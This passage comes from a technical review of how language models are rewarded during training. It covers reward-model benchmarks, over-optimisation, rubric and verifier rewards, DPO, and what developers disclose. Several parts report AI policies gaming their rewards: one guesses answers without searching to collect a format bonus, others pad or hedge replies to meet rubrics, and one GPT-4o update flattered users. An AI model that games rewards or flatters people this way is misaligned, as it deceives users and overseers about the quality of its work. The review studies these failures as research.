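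They also trained 120 reward models to see what raises the score. Abilities carry over from the base model, much as value biases do in open reward models. With the same preference pairs, a reward model built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, while one built on its instruction-following version scored 72.8. A reward model built on the small Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 on mathematics, higher than one built on a Llama model ten times its size. The choice of preference pairs affected factuality and focus. Starting from an early version of Tülu 3 8B, training on the Tülu data gave 74.3 on factuality and 71.3 on focus, while training on Skywork's data gave 62.9 and 93.7. Combining the two datasets gave the best average for every base model.

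### Selecting replies and training on them

A reward model can improve a system without further training through best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N replies and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 replies per prompt, on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the replies it selected was 0.87.

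The results were different for reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the early version of Tülu 3 8B, which had averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table shows six of the results. Its last two columns come from different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward model built on | Preference pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after reinforcement learning |
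|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, final version | Tülu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, early version | Tülu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, early version | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, early version | Tülu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, early version | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

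A very bad reward model ruins the policy, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.7 on the benchmark produced almost equally good policies. Each policy's figure is the best it reached at any point in training, under the best settings found. The figures show how much a reward model can improve a policy if training stops at the right time, but they don't show any later decline.

The Llama-based reward model in the last row had the highest benchmark score of the 17 but barely improved the policy. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B both descend from the same raw Llama model but differ in their later training, or lineage. Malik and colleagues did not train with reward models from other families, such as Qwen, because those models split text into tokens differently, which complicates the software. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring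 reward model's recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage instead of downloading the finished reward model.

It is unclear why lineage matters so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, but this can't fully explain the effect. In the best-of-16 test, the replies came from the same early Tülu model that the researchers later trained, and the Llama-based reward model selected better replies than any Tülu-based one did. The Llama-based model could therefore rank the policy's replies at the start of training, so the problem probably comes from the size of the gaps between its scores or from the replies the policy learned to write later.

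### When score gaps are too small to learn from

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of a reward model's scores, while reinforcement learning also uses their size. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, because of this difference, a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. The quantity that matters is the reward variance, which is the average squared difference between the scores of the policy's own replies to a prompt and their mean.

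Suppose a policy writes a good, a middling and a poor reply equally often, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Reply | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Poor | 0 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

A ranks all three pairs correctly. B ranks the poor reply above the middling one, so its accuracy is 67%. In the simplest kind of policy, each reply has its own adjustable number, and a higher number makes the reply more probable. A training step multiplies the reply's probability by the difference between its score and the average score, then adds the result to the reply's number. The good reply's number rises by 0.01/3, or 0.003, with A and by 0.5/3, or 0.17, with B. After one step, the average true quality has risen from 0.500 to 0.501 with A and to 0.530 with B, despite B's mistake.

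Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. This result holds for ordinary language models, but their proof that training can improve a policy much faster with an inaccurate reward model than with an accurate one covers only the simple kind of policy in the example.

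Multiplying A's scores by 50 would speed up learning, but it would also make the KL penalty 50 times weaker relative to the reward, so the policy would end up further from its starting point. Rescaling also doesn't help if a reward model's scores differ mainly between kinds of output the policy never produces. If A scored gibberish at −10 and the policy never wrote gibberish, A's scores would vary widely on a benchmark but hardly at all in training. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

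The main experiment trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, and used another reward model's scores in place of people's true preferences. Five reward models learned from different mixtures of Pythia's own replies and replies by other models. A sixth ranked replies in the true order but gave them scores that were closer together. Pythia improved much more slowly with this sixth model than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised true quality faster than training on the true scores.

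After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These correlations come from seven sets of scores, one of which the researchers had designed to have high accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation does not establish a general rule. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own scores but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate. Which of the four worked best depended on the policy.

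The same experiments show a weakness of benchmarks, which test reward models on replies by other systems. A reward model trained only on such replies ranked 76% of them correctly but only 59% of the policy's own. One trained only on the policy's replies ranked 63% of the other systems' replies correctly and 66% of the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other systems' replies but low accuracy on the policy's own were poor for training.

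Viswanathan and colleagues argue that variance in reward helps a policy learn when it separates good replies from bad ones, but teaches it something irrelevant when it separates equally good replies. They propose measuring the two separately. "Discriminative ability" is the chance that a better reply scores higher, and "specificity" is the chance that equally good replies get about the same score. On the Ties prompts, the first Skywork model had a discriminative ability of 99% and a specificity of 42%.

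### Over-optimisation

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how over-optimisation develops as a policy moves away from its starting point. They used a large reward model in place of people to label the training data for smaller reward models. They then optimised against a small reward model and tracked the large one's score. The small model's score kept rising, while the large one's rose, levelled off and then fell.

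For best-of-N sampling, a simple curve fitted the results:

gain in true quality = d × (a − b·d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when the divergence is 4, which is roughly the divergence produced by choosing the best of 150 replies. At a divergence of 9, the gain has fallen to 0.75. For reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces the second d in the formula. Larger reward models had a higher peak. Lambert and colleagues instead describe over-optimisation as replies that keep changing without a higher score, which would waste training. The danger in Gao's curves is that the score keeps improving while the gain falls, so the score doesn't reveal the decline.

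Later studies found the same pattern using real tests instead of a simulated judge. Frick and colleagues used reward models to pick one of up to 32 replies to each of a set of coding problems. With many of the reward models, the share of correct picks rose and then fell as the number of replies grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong reply with a very high score. Razin and colleagues found that true quality leveled off, and sometimes fell, when they trained for long enough on an imperfect reward model.

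Viswanathan and colleagues produced the effect on purpose. They trained a reward model on pairs, 80% of which rewarded following instructions and 20% of which rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". The policy first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its replies with hedges. Its answer to a riddle changed from a fairly direct "casino" to sentences with "possibly" in nearly every clause. When the researchers gave replies with similar scores the same reward, the policy settled on a plain answer and kept following instructions.

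Grouping scores had mixed results with public reward models. It lowered the score of one model, GRM, on the Ties test from 67.7 to 45.1. Yet under a weak KL penalty, a policy trained on GRM's grouped scores solved 45.9% of problems on a mathematics test, against 39.5% with the original scores. The policy had solved 47.2% before training, so grouping mostly limited the decline. In another setting, one of three runs with grouped scores collapsed and pulled the average down from 51.6% to 33.4%. The researchers don't count this difference as significant because the runs varied so much. Grouping also lengthened training by about 15%.

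### Robustness to small changes

Users make typing errors and write in many languages, so a reward model that works on clean test prompts may fail on real ones. Zang and colleagues built Reward Auditor, released in December 2025, to test for this. It applies five kinds of change to prompts, such as adding typing errors or a random web link at the end, and five to pairs of replies, such as replacing words with synonyms or translating the text. It then measures how much the reward model's confidence in the better reply falls. It divides the average fall by the standard deviation of the falls to get an effect size, and checks whether a fall of that size could be due to chance.

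Twenty-two of 26 reward models became significantly less confident about chat replies after translation. The leader on RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, became significantly less confident under six of the ten changes. Its effect size for synonyms, 0.45, was the largest of the 26 models. Even a meaningless web link after the prompt lowered its confidence, with an effect size of 0.26. Reward models were steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

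A reward model may rank translated replies correctly and be right to be less confident about them, so Zang and colleagues checked whether the weaknesses matter in training. They used five reward models with small falls and five with large ones, each to train two copies of Llama 3 8B, one on clean text and one on altered text. GPT-5 then compared the two copies. The larger a reward model's falls, the worse the copy trained on altered text did against the other, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing reward models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation more likely. The comparison also measures only how much worse a policy gets when trained on altered text, so a reward model could do well on it and still produce a mediocre policy.

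### Tests that now exist

In 2023 Lambert and colleagues called for tools to measure the values and potential harms in reward models. Researchers have since built several, at least for open reward models. Consistency tests are the most developed, and include RM-Bench, Reward Auditor, and benchmarks for paraphrases and other languages.

Red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures, has made less progress. Researchers have searched vocabularies for words with extreme scores, and best-of-N curves show when sampling more replies turns up ones that the reward model scores too highly. A policy in training searches far more widely than either method, so a short trial run with separate checks on quality is probably still the best way to find bad replies with high scores.

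Malik and colleagues published benchmark scores for reward models after one, two and three passes through the training data. A second pass often helped, although the common advice is to stop after one. At their highest learning rate, however, the score fell from 55.6 to 52.9 and then to 49.8. Policies trained with the reward models from the first and third passes of that run scored 60.7 and 60.2, so the policy's score fell by only half a point when the reward model's fell by almost six.

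## Rewards that do not come from a separately trained preference model

By 2026, a score learned from human comparisons was usually only one of several reward signals used to train a language model. Some rewards now come from programs that check answers, and others from language models that apply written standards. Developers can also train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. The 2023 paper found that costs, rewards and preferences were merged in one number. They are easier to tell apart in some of these methods and harder in others.

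### Which signals developers use

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open base model in eight stages. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate example answers, and the other seven use reinforcement learning. Programs check the answers to mathematics problems, and unit tests check code. Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a reply, provide the reward for following instructions. The model then learns to use tools, repair software and search the web. Only the last stage uses a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, from the series that leads RewardBench 2.

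The team put this stage last because a policy can exploit a learned reward more easily than a unit test, and starting late gives the policy less time to do so. The stage raised the model's win rate on a creative writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The team used only prompts from Anthropic's public preference data, because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether replies met complex instructions.

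Other developers divide the work in a similar way but differ in how they handle open-ended replies. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the training of MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft offers through its cloud service. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) cover open-weight models.

| Model | Reward for mathematics and code | Reward for open-ended replies |
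|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air (Amazon) | Answer checks and unit tests | Rubrics, then an open reward model |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | Answer checks, some by a language model, and unit tests | A reward model trained on human ratings, language-model judges and automatic checks |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and test cases | The policy itself, judging by rubrics |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (NVIDIA) | Verifiable rewards | A reward model that writes out its reasoning before it compares two replies |
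| Mellum 2 (JetBrains) | Automatic checks | None, because every prompt has an automatic check |

According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the training data for NVIDIA's reward model still include human preferences, such as choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trains with checking programs and reward models at the same time, sending each reply to the one for its task. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses the term "verifiable reward" loosely, applying it to a stage that includes chat and safety, although few questions about either have a definite answer.

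### Rewards from checking programs

A verifiable reward resembles an engineer's cost function because someone wrote it in advance and can say exactly where it is wrong. For example, a user might ask for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The developer's two tests check that the list 3, 1, 2 gives 2 and that the list 9, 4, 7, 5, 6 gives 6. One reply contains a function that sorts the list and returns the middle item. It passes both tests and earns a reward of 1. But for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3 instead of 2.5, the average of the two middle items. A correct function would also earn 1, so training does not favor it over the faulty one.

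A developer who notices the mistake can add the list 1, 2, 3, 4 as a third test, which drops the faulty function's reward to 0. Correcting a reward model would take new comparisons and more training. Even with the extra test, the reward does not depend on whether the code is readable or whether it reorders the user's list as a side effect. Unlike the cost of a lane position, a set of tests has to match what the user wanted, so it can be inaccurate in the same way as a reward model.

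Policies do find such gaps. Chang and colleagues trained a model to search the web and gave it a small bonus for putting its final answer in the required format. The policy learned to earn the bonus by guessing without searching. They removed the bonus and gave a positive reward only if the policy made at least two successful tool calls. A policy can still search twice and then answer from memory, so the researchers check the transcripts for this.

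*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. That is plausible for errors that fall at random, since they tend to average out, but the incomplete median test rewards the same faulty function every time. The paper also notes that being able to check an answer doesn't settle what else to reward, or by how much. Microsoft AI settles this with a formula:

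reward = task reward + 0.5 × language term − 0.25 × length term

The language term starts at 1 and loses 0.005 for each non-English word in the model's reasoning, because mixed languages tended to accompany unstable training. The length term is the reply's share of the maximum length, multiplied by the share of attempts that solve the problem, so long answers to easy problems lose the most. Suppose a correct answer has a task reward of 1, contains 20 non-English words and takes up half the maximum length, on a problem that the model solves 80% of the time. Its language term is 0.9 and its length term is 0.4, so its reward is 1 + (0.5 × 0.9) − (0.25 × 0.4) = 1.35. The 0.25 weight on length is a cost weight in the engineering sense, like the weight on steering. Microsoft chose it and later set it to zero to allow longer reasoning.

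The KL penalty has become less common in this kind of training. Chang and colleagues set it to zero for mathematics, and Microsoft AI's objective omits it. Both teams limit the size of each update instead. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective discourages the policy from exploiting a flaw in the reward.

A check reflects the judgement of its author, which may be a language model. For the instruction-following stage, Chang and colleagues had a large Qwen model write many of the instructions and the Python functions that check them. An outsider with the prompts and checks can run any reply through them and find the line of code it failed. This reveals much more than a reward model's score.

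### Rubrics, constitutions and judges

Most requests have no definite answer to check, so developers write down what a good reply should do and let a language model judge whether it does. A rubric usually lists criteria for one prompt. The judge typically marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A constitution is a set of general principles for all prompts. In 2022, Anthropic had a language model choose which of two replies better followed a principle, then trained a reward model on those choices.

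*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that this formula lets a reply make up for a serious omission with easy points. Suppose a user describes severe chest pain. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to telling them to call an ambulance, and a weight of 2 to each of four other criteria, such as listing possible causes. A reply that meets those four but never mentions an ambulance scores 8/13, or 0.62, while one that tells the user to call an ambulance and meets one other criterion scores 7/13, or 0.54. Chang and colleagues avoid this by giving a reward only if a reply meets every criterion, and by leaving out optional ones. When they included optional criteria, about ten per prompt, the policy wrote long, repetitive replies that tried to cover them all.

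Rubrics come close to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to train assistants on standards rather than bare rankings. But a judge still has to apply the standard, and the standard may leave out important things. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models then checked the judges' decisions.

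On medical questions with the weaker judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was crediting a two-part criterion when the reply met only one part.

A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without them it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained policy's replies were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for containing something, and it is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. No people compared the replies, so this result depends on the panel's judgment, although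 its members agreed with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other.

A language model used as a judge has learned preferences of its own, often from RLHF. For example, chatbots used as judges favour flattering replies more than people do. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge and could reliably produce policies that exploited them. The criteria a judge applies can also come from preferences. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a language model writes criteria to explain a recorded choice between two outputs, and the method keeps them only if a judge applying them makes the same choice.

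DeepSeek goes furthest by having the policy judge its own replies and training it to judge well. The company reports that this gives robust scores with few human annotations. The risk is that a model probably won't penalise a mistake it can't recognise.

A rubric reward depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the criteria and on how the judge model applies them. Outsiders can read and dispute a published rubric, which they can't do with a reward model's weights. To find out what the judge model gives credit for, they also need the model itself and its instructions.

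### Combining the signals

Reward signals from different sources have no common scale. Microsoft AI's reward model scores replies from 1 to 5, and the reward is the probability it assigns to a 5. In an audit, 87.8% of the replies that broke Microsoft's safety policy still scored 3 or higher. A weighted average of quality and safety scores could therefore give an unsafe but well-written reply a high reward. Microsoft instead gives the lowest possible reward to any reply that its safety judge rejects, whatever the other scores. For some other prompts, the quality score counts only if all the replies in a group tie on following the instructions.

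These rules rank one quality above any amount of another, which an ordinary weighted sum cannot do. But the lowest reward is still finite, so the policy with the highest average reward may have a small chance of giving an unsafe reply.

Training can also discard information about how much better one reply is than another. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of replies to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one reply out of 16 beats the other 15, which are tied, its adjusted reward is 3.75, whether it won by 1 point or by 0.1. A slight inconsistency in a judge's scores can then affect the policy as much as a solved problem. Chang and colleagues left out the division for web search and got better results at every point where they compared the two versions.

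The distinction between costs, rewards and preferences still fits this kind of training, and in one way it fits better than it did in 2023. Microsoft's length penalty is a cost that an engineer chose, and its reward model estimates what people prefer. The algorithm maximises a reward that includes both, but a developer can examine and change each separately. Language-model judges are harder to classify because they apply written standards in a way that is learned.

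### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the preference pairs but needs no separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r = β log(new probability / starting probability) + β log Z

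Because Z depends only on the prompt, β log Z is the same for every reply to that prompt and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. What remains, β log(new probability / starting probability), is the implicit reward. DPO puts it into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of a reward model's score:

loss = log(1 + exp(implicit reward of rejected reply − implicit reward of chosen reply))

Training adjusts the policy's own probabilities to lower this loss. In the earlier example with β at 0.4, one reply's probability rose from 50% to 88%, so its implicit reward is 0.4 × log(0.88/0.50), or 0.23. The other reply's probability fell from 50% to 12%, so its implicit reward is 0.4 × log(0.12/0.50), or −0.57. The two implicit rewards differ by 0.80, as do the original scores of 1.2 and 0.4.

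DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected replies, so it can fall even if the chosen reply becomes less likely. Suppose the chosen reply's probability falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected reply's from 10% to 1%. The gap has grown from 0 to β × log 5, but 14% of the probability has moved to replies that nobody compared. In reinforcement learning, the policy would generate some of those replies and the reward model would score them. Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning for their last stage so that the reward would act on the policy's own replies. DPO remains in use, and *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tests its rubric rewards with both DPO and GRPO.

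Lambert and colleagues predicted in 2023 that removing the reward model "would make the encoding of values more opaque", though it might also leave less room for a badly specified reward. The prediction about opacity is only partly right, because anyone with the weights of the policy and its starting model can compute the implicit reward of any reply from the summed log-probabilities of its tokens under each model. They could score every one-word answer to a question, as Christian and colleagues did with reward models. They don't need to know β to rank the answers, because it changes the size of the implicit rewards but not their order.

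Developers can test a separate reward model before they train a policy on it, but DPO's implicit reward changes along with the policy. If the policy turns out badly, it is hard to tell whether the preference pairs or the optimisation was at fault. The implicit reward is also calculated from the ratio of the policy's probabilities to its starting model's, so a value that the policy keeps unchanged from that model, such as a leaning towards "freedom", cancels out. An auditor would have to look for it in the policy's own probabilities.

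A model trained with DPO reflects the judgement of whoever labelled the preference pairs. Outsiders can inspect that judgement by reading the pairs or by comparing the trained model with the reference model. If the developer publishes neither the pairs nor the two models, outsiders cannot compute the implicit reward. They could not have examined a private reward model either, so DPO makes little difference to what the public can learn about closed systems.

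## What developers have published about their reward models

NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI have released preference data and reward models that anyone can download and test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe the rewards behind their main products only briefly. The most revealing public accounts of OpenAI's current rewards are two reports the company wrote after its models misbehaved.

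### Seven layers of disclosure

A developer can publish up to seven things about a reward model, and each lets outsiders check something different:

- The fact that the developer used a reward model shows only what kind of training took place.
- The base model and its size show where the reward model may have inherited preferences from.
- The preference data let outsiders look for patterns, such as a leaning towards long replies, and train a similar model.
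- The instructions to labellers help to separate labellers' own tastes from standards that the developer set.
- Evaluation results, such as accuracy on held-out comparisons, show how well the reward model predicts people's choices.
- The weighting of the reward signals shows how much the reward model matters if there are several.
- The weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, let anyone score any reply.

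Even when a developer publishes a reward model's weights, other disclosures are still needed. Someone with only the weights can find out that the model favours lists, but not whether the developer told labellers to favour them.

In the table, "named" means the developer mentioned a kind of data without giving amounts, and "described" means it gave amounts or methods. A dash marks a reward model released without a policy trained on it.

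| Model or release | Base and size | Preference data | Instructions | Evaluation | Weighting of signals | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | Yes | Described | Published, later removed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | Yes | Described | In part | Yes | Yes | No |
| HelpSteer2 (NVIDIA, 2024) | Yes | Released | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute, 2024) | Yes | Released | Prompt for an AI judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
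| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | Yes | Described | In outline | Yes | – | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Yes | Described | Prompt for an AI judge | One failure | Yes | No |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba, 2025) | No | Named | No | No | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google, 2025) | No | Named | No | No | No | No |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic, 2025) | No | Named | For 2022 models only | No | No | No |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, 2025–26) | No | Named | Model Spec only | After two failures | No | No |

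### The position in 2023

OpenAI disclosed most of these layers for InstructGPT. The reward model was a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. It correctly predicted 72% of choices by the labellers who had supplied its training data and 70% of choices by other labellers. OpenAI also published its full instructions to labellers, several pages on how to rank replies for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Lambert says the company later deleted this document, and he now hosts a copy he recovered. He adds that AI companies and their data vendors agree on detailed instructions for every task, but outsiders normally don't see them.

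In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training method. The only part of the training it described was a set of GPT-4 classifiers that rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and it included a rubric that these classifiers used.

Meta disclosed much more about Llama 2 that July. It had collected over 1.4 million comparisons and trained two reward models on them, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both starting from versions of the chat model. Meta also published its rule for combining their scores. It used the safety score if the prompt was of a risky kind or if that score fell below 0.15, and otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On Meta's own test data, each reward model predicted slightly under two-thirds of labellers' choices.

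Meta released the Llama 2 chat models but not the reward models or the preference comparisons, so outsiders could not test explanations of the chat models' behaviour. For example, Lambert and Calandra blamed the reward models for Llama 2's refusal to explain how to kill a Linux process. With the reward models' weights, anyone could have checked this by comparing the scores for the refusal and a useful answer.

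### Open reward models and preference data

Lambert considers NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets the best examples of human preference data published with its collection method. HelpSteer2 contains about 10,000 pairs of replies. Several people rated each reply from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity, so users can see which quality a labeller thought was lacking. HelpSteer3, from 2025, has more than 40,000 comparisons and also covers code and languages other than English.

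Few developers have followed, partly because of cost and contract terms. A typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, according to Lambert, and buyers throw out much of the first batches while they work out what they want. Contracts also often restrict buyers from releasing the data, so developers that want to publish it may not be allowed to.

In 2024, Skywork, a Chinese developer, released the 80,000 preference pairs it used to train its first reward models. Its second series has eight reward models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. They were trained on 26 million pairs that people and language models selected and labelled together. Amazon used one of these models, rather than one of its own, for the last stage of training Rufus-Air, so anyone can examine the reward that Rufus-Air received in that stage.

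The Allen Institute released the preference data, code and reward model for Tülu 3. GPT-4o judged the replies, so the data record an AI system's choices rather than people's. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward came from automatic checks. The reward model was only the starting point for a second network that estimates how much reward to expect, so someone studying it alone would learn little about what Tülu 3 was rewarded for. NVIDIA went further with Nemotron 3 Nano, releasing the reward model it had used in the RLHF stage.

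Almost everything researchers know about the internals of trained reward models comes from open releases like these. It is unknown how far what they have learned applies to the reward models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, have grown long, but they mostly cover how the finished model behaves. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documents for Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. It found the most extensive safety evaluations in the GPT-5 documents, including tests for deception and flattery. It considered the Claude 4.5 documents the most detailed, with studies of the model's internal workings and of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task as intended. Such tests can reveal a flaw in a reward without showing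 what the reward was.

For Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that it used human feedback, a constitution based on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and training in selected character traits. It said that workers on data platforms help by selecting the replies they prefer, and called further details of its human data proprietary. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* collects these statements for a yearly index of AI companies by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The Stanford researchers gave Anthropic no credit for labelling instructions it had described in 2022 because it was unclear whether they were still in use.

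In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Rewarding this reasoning could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included an incident that exposed the chain of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot", according to the outline in *Anthropic Risk Report* by thezvi (2026). The incident may not have involved Opus 4.5, but it suggests that a policy statement is weaker evidence than an audit of the training run, because a developer can expose text to a reward without meaning to.

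OpenAI gives less detail about its human data. In its submission to the Stanford index for its o3 model, it stated that it had put an extra order of magnitude of computing into reinforcement learning. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records no information on what the training aimed at, who supplied new human data or what instructions they received. GPT-5.5 was released in April 2026, and in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI says that it and its vendors "create data" for a wide variety of tasks, giving the example of work with experienced professionals on realistic office tasks. It doesn't say whether these professionals wrote answers, compared them or drew up rubrics, which would lead to different kinds of reward.

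Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Flash lists "human preference" data among the material for later training but doesn't give its amount or origin. The technical report on Gemini 2.5 adds that the reward combined a reward model fitted to human preferences with a language model that graded replies by rubrics. It doesn't give the size of either model or how the two were weighted. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives the company no point even for disclosing how it acquires data, because Google wrote only that it used "most of these industry methods".

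Microsoft AI published its reward formula for MAI-Thinking-1 and an audit of how the reward model scored unsafe replies. Other companies leave out this sort of audit result.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek has described a reward model in more detail than any of the three large American companies has recently. It trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies, according to the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. An earlier DeepSeek model had judged each pair several times, with the order of the replies varied to reduce any bias towards the first. DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with replies marked safe or unsafe. The paper also shows a case of over-optimisation, in which the helpfulness score rose while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek released R1's weights but not those of the reward models.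 For the later DeepSeek-V4, the policy itself judges open-ended replies, so releasing the policy also released the judge, but reproducing its scores would also require the rubrics and prompts.

Alibaba's report on Qwen 3 divides rewards into three types: rules, a language model that compares an answer with a reference answer, and, for questions with no reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences. The report describes the purpose of each type but not the amount of preference data, the labellers or the reward model's accuracy.

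### The flattery update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's explanation of its April update, describes the company's rewards unusually directly. During reinforcement learning, several signals rate each reply on whether it is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its "primary reward signal", which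 had been limiting flattery. The other changes included better use of a user's earlier conversations, which can also make flattery worse.

Adding a new signal can weaken an old one without reversing its ranking. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' votes gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.7 and the votes 0.3, the honest reply still scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.69, but the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.13. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy would choose the flattering reply 2% of the time under the primary signal alone and 21% of the time under the combined signal. If the votes had more than about 44% of the weight, the flattering reply would score higher.

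OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the change. Its standard evaluations looked good, and none of the tests that decide whether a model is released measured flattery. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but this trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. It has since promised to test for flattery and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the other figures look good.

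OpenAI's explanation leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check it. OpenAI did not say whether the primary signal was a trained reward model, what data that signal came from, how votes were converted into a reward or how much weight each signal had. It also published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It called its findings an "early assessment" and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The account is plausible, since votes record what users enjoy and not whether the answer was right, but there is no public measurement of how much the votes contributed.

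### The goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced ChatGPT's overuse of "goblin" and "gremlin", often in metaphors, to a reward. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI saw little cause for alarm until GPT-5.4, when such mentions became much more common. The increase was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles ChatGPT offered. This personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy reply therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as other replies did.

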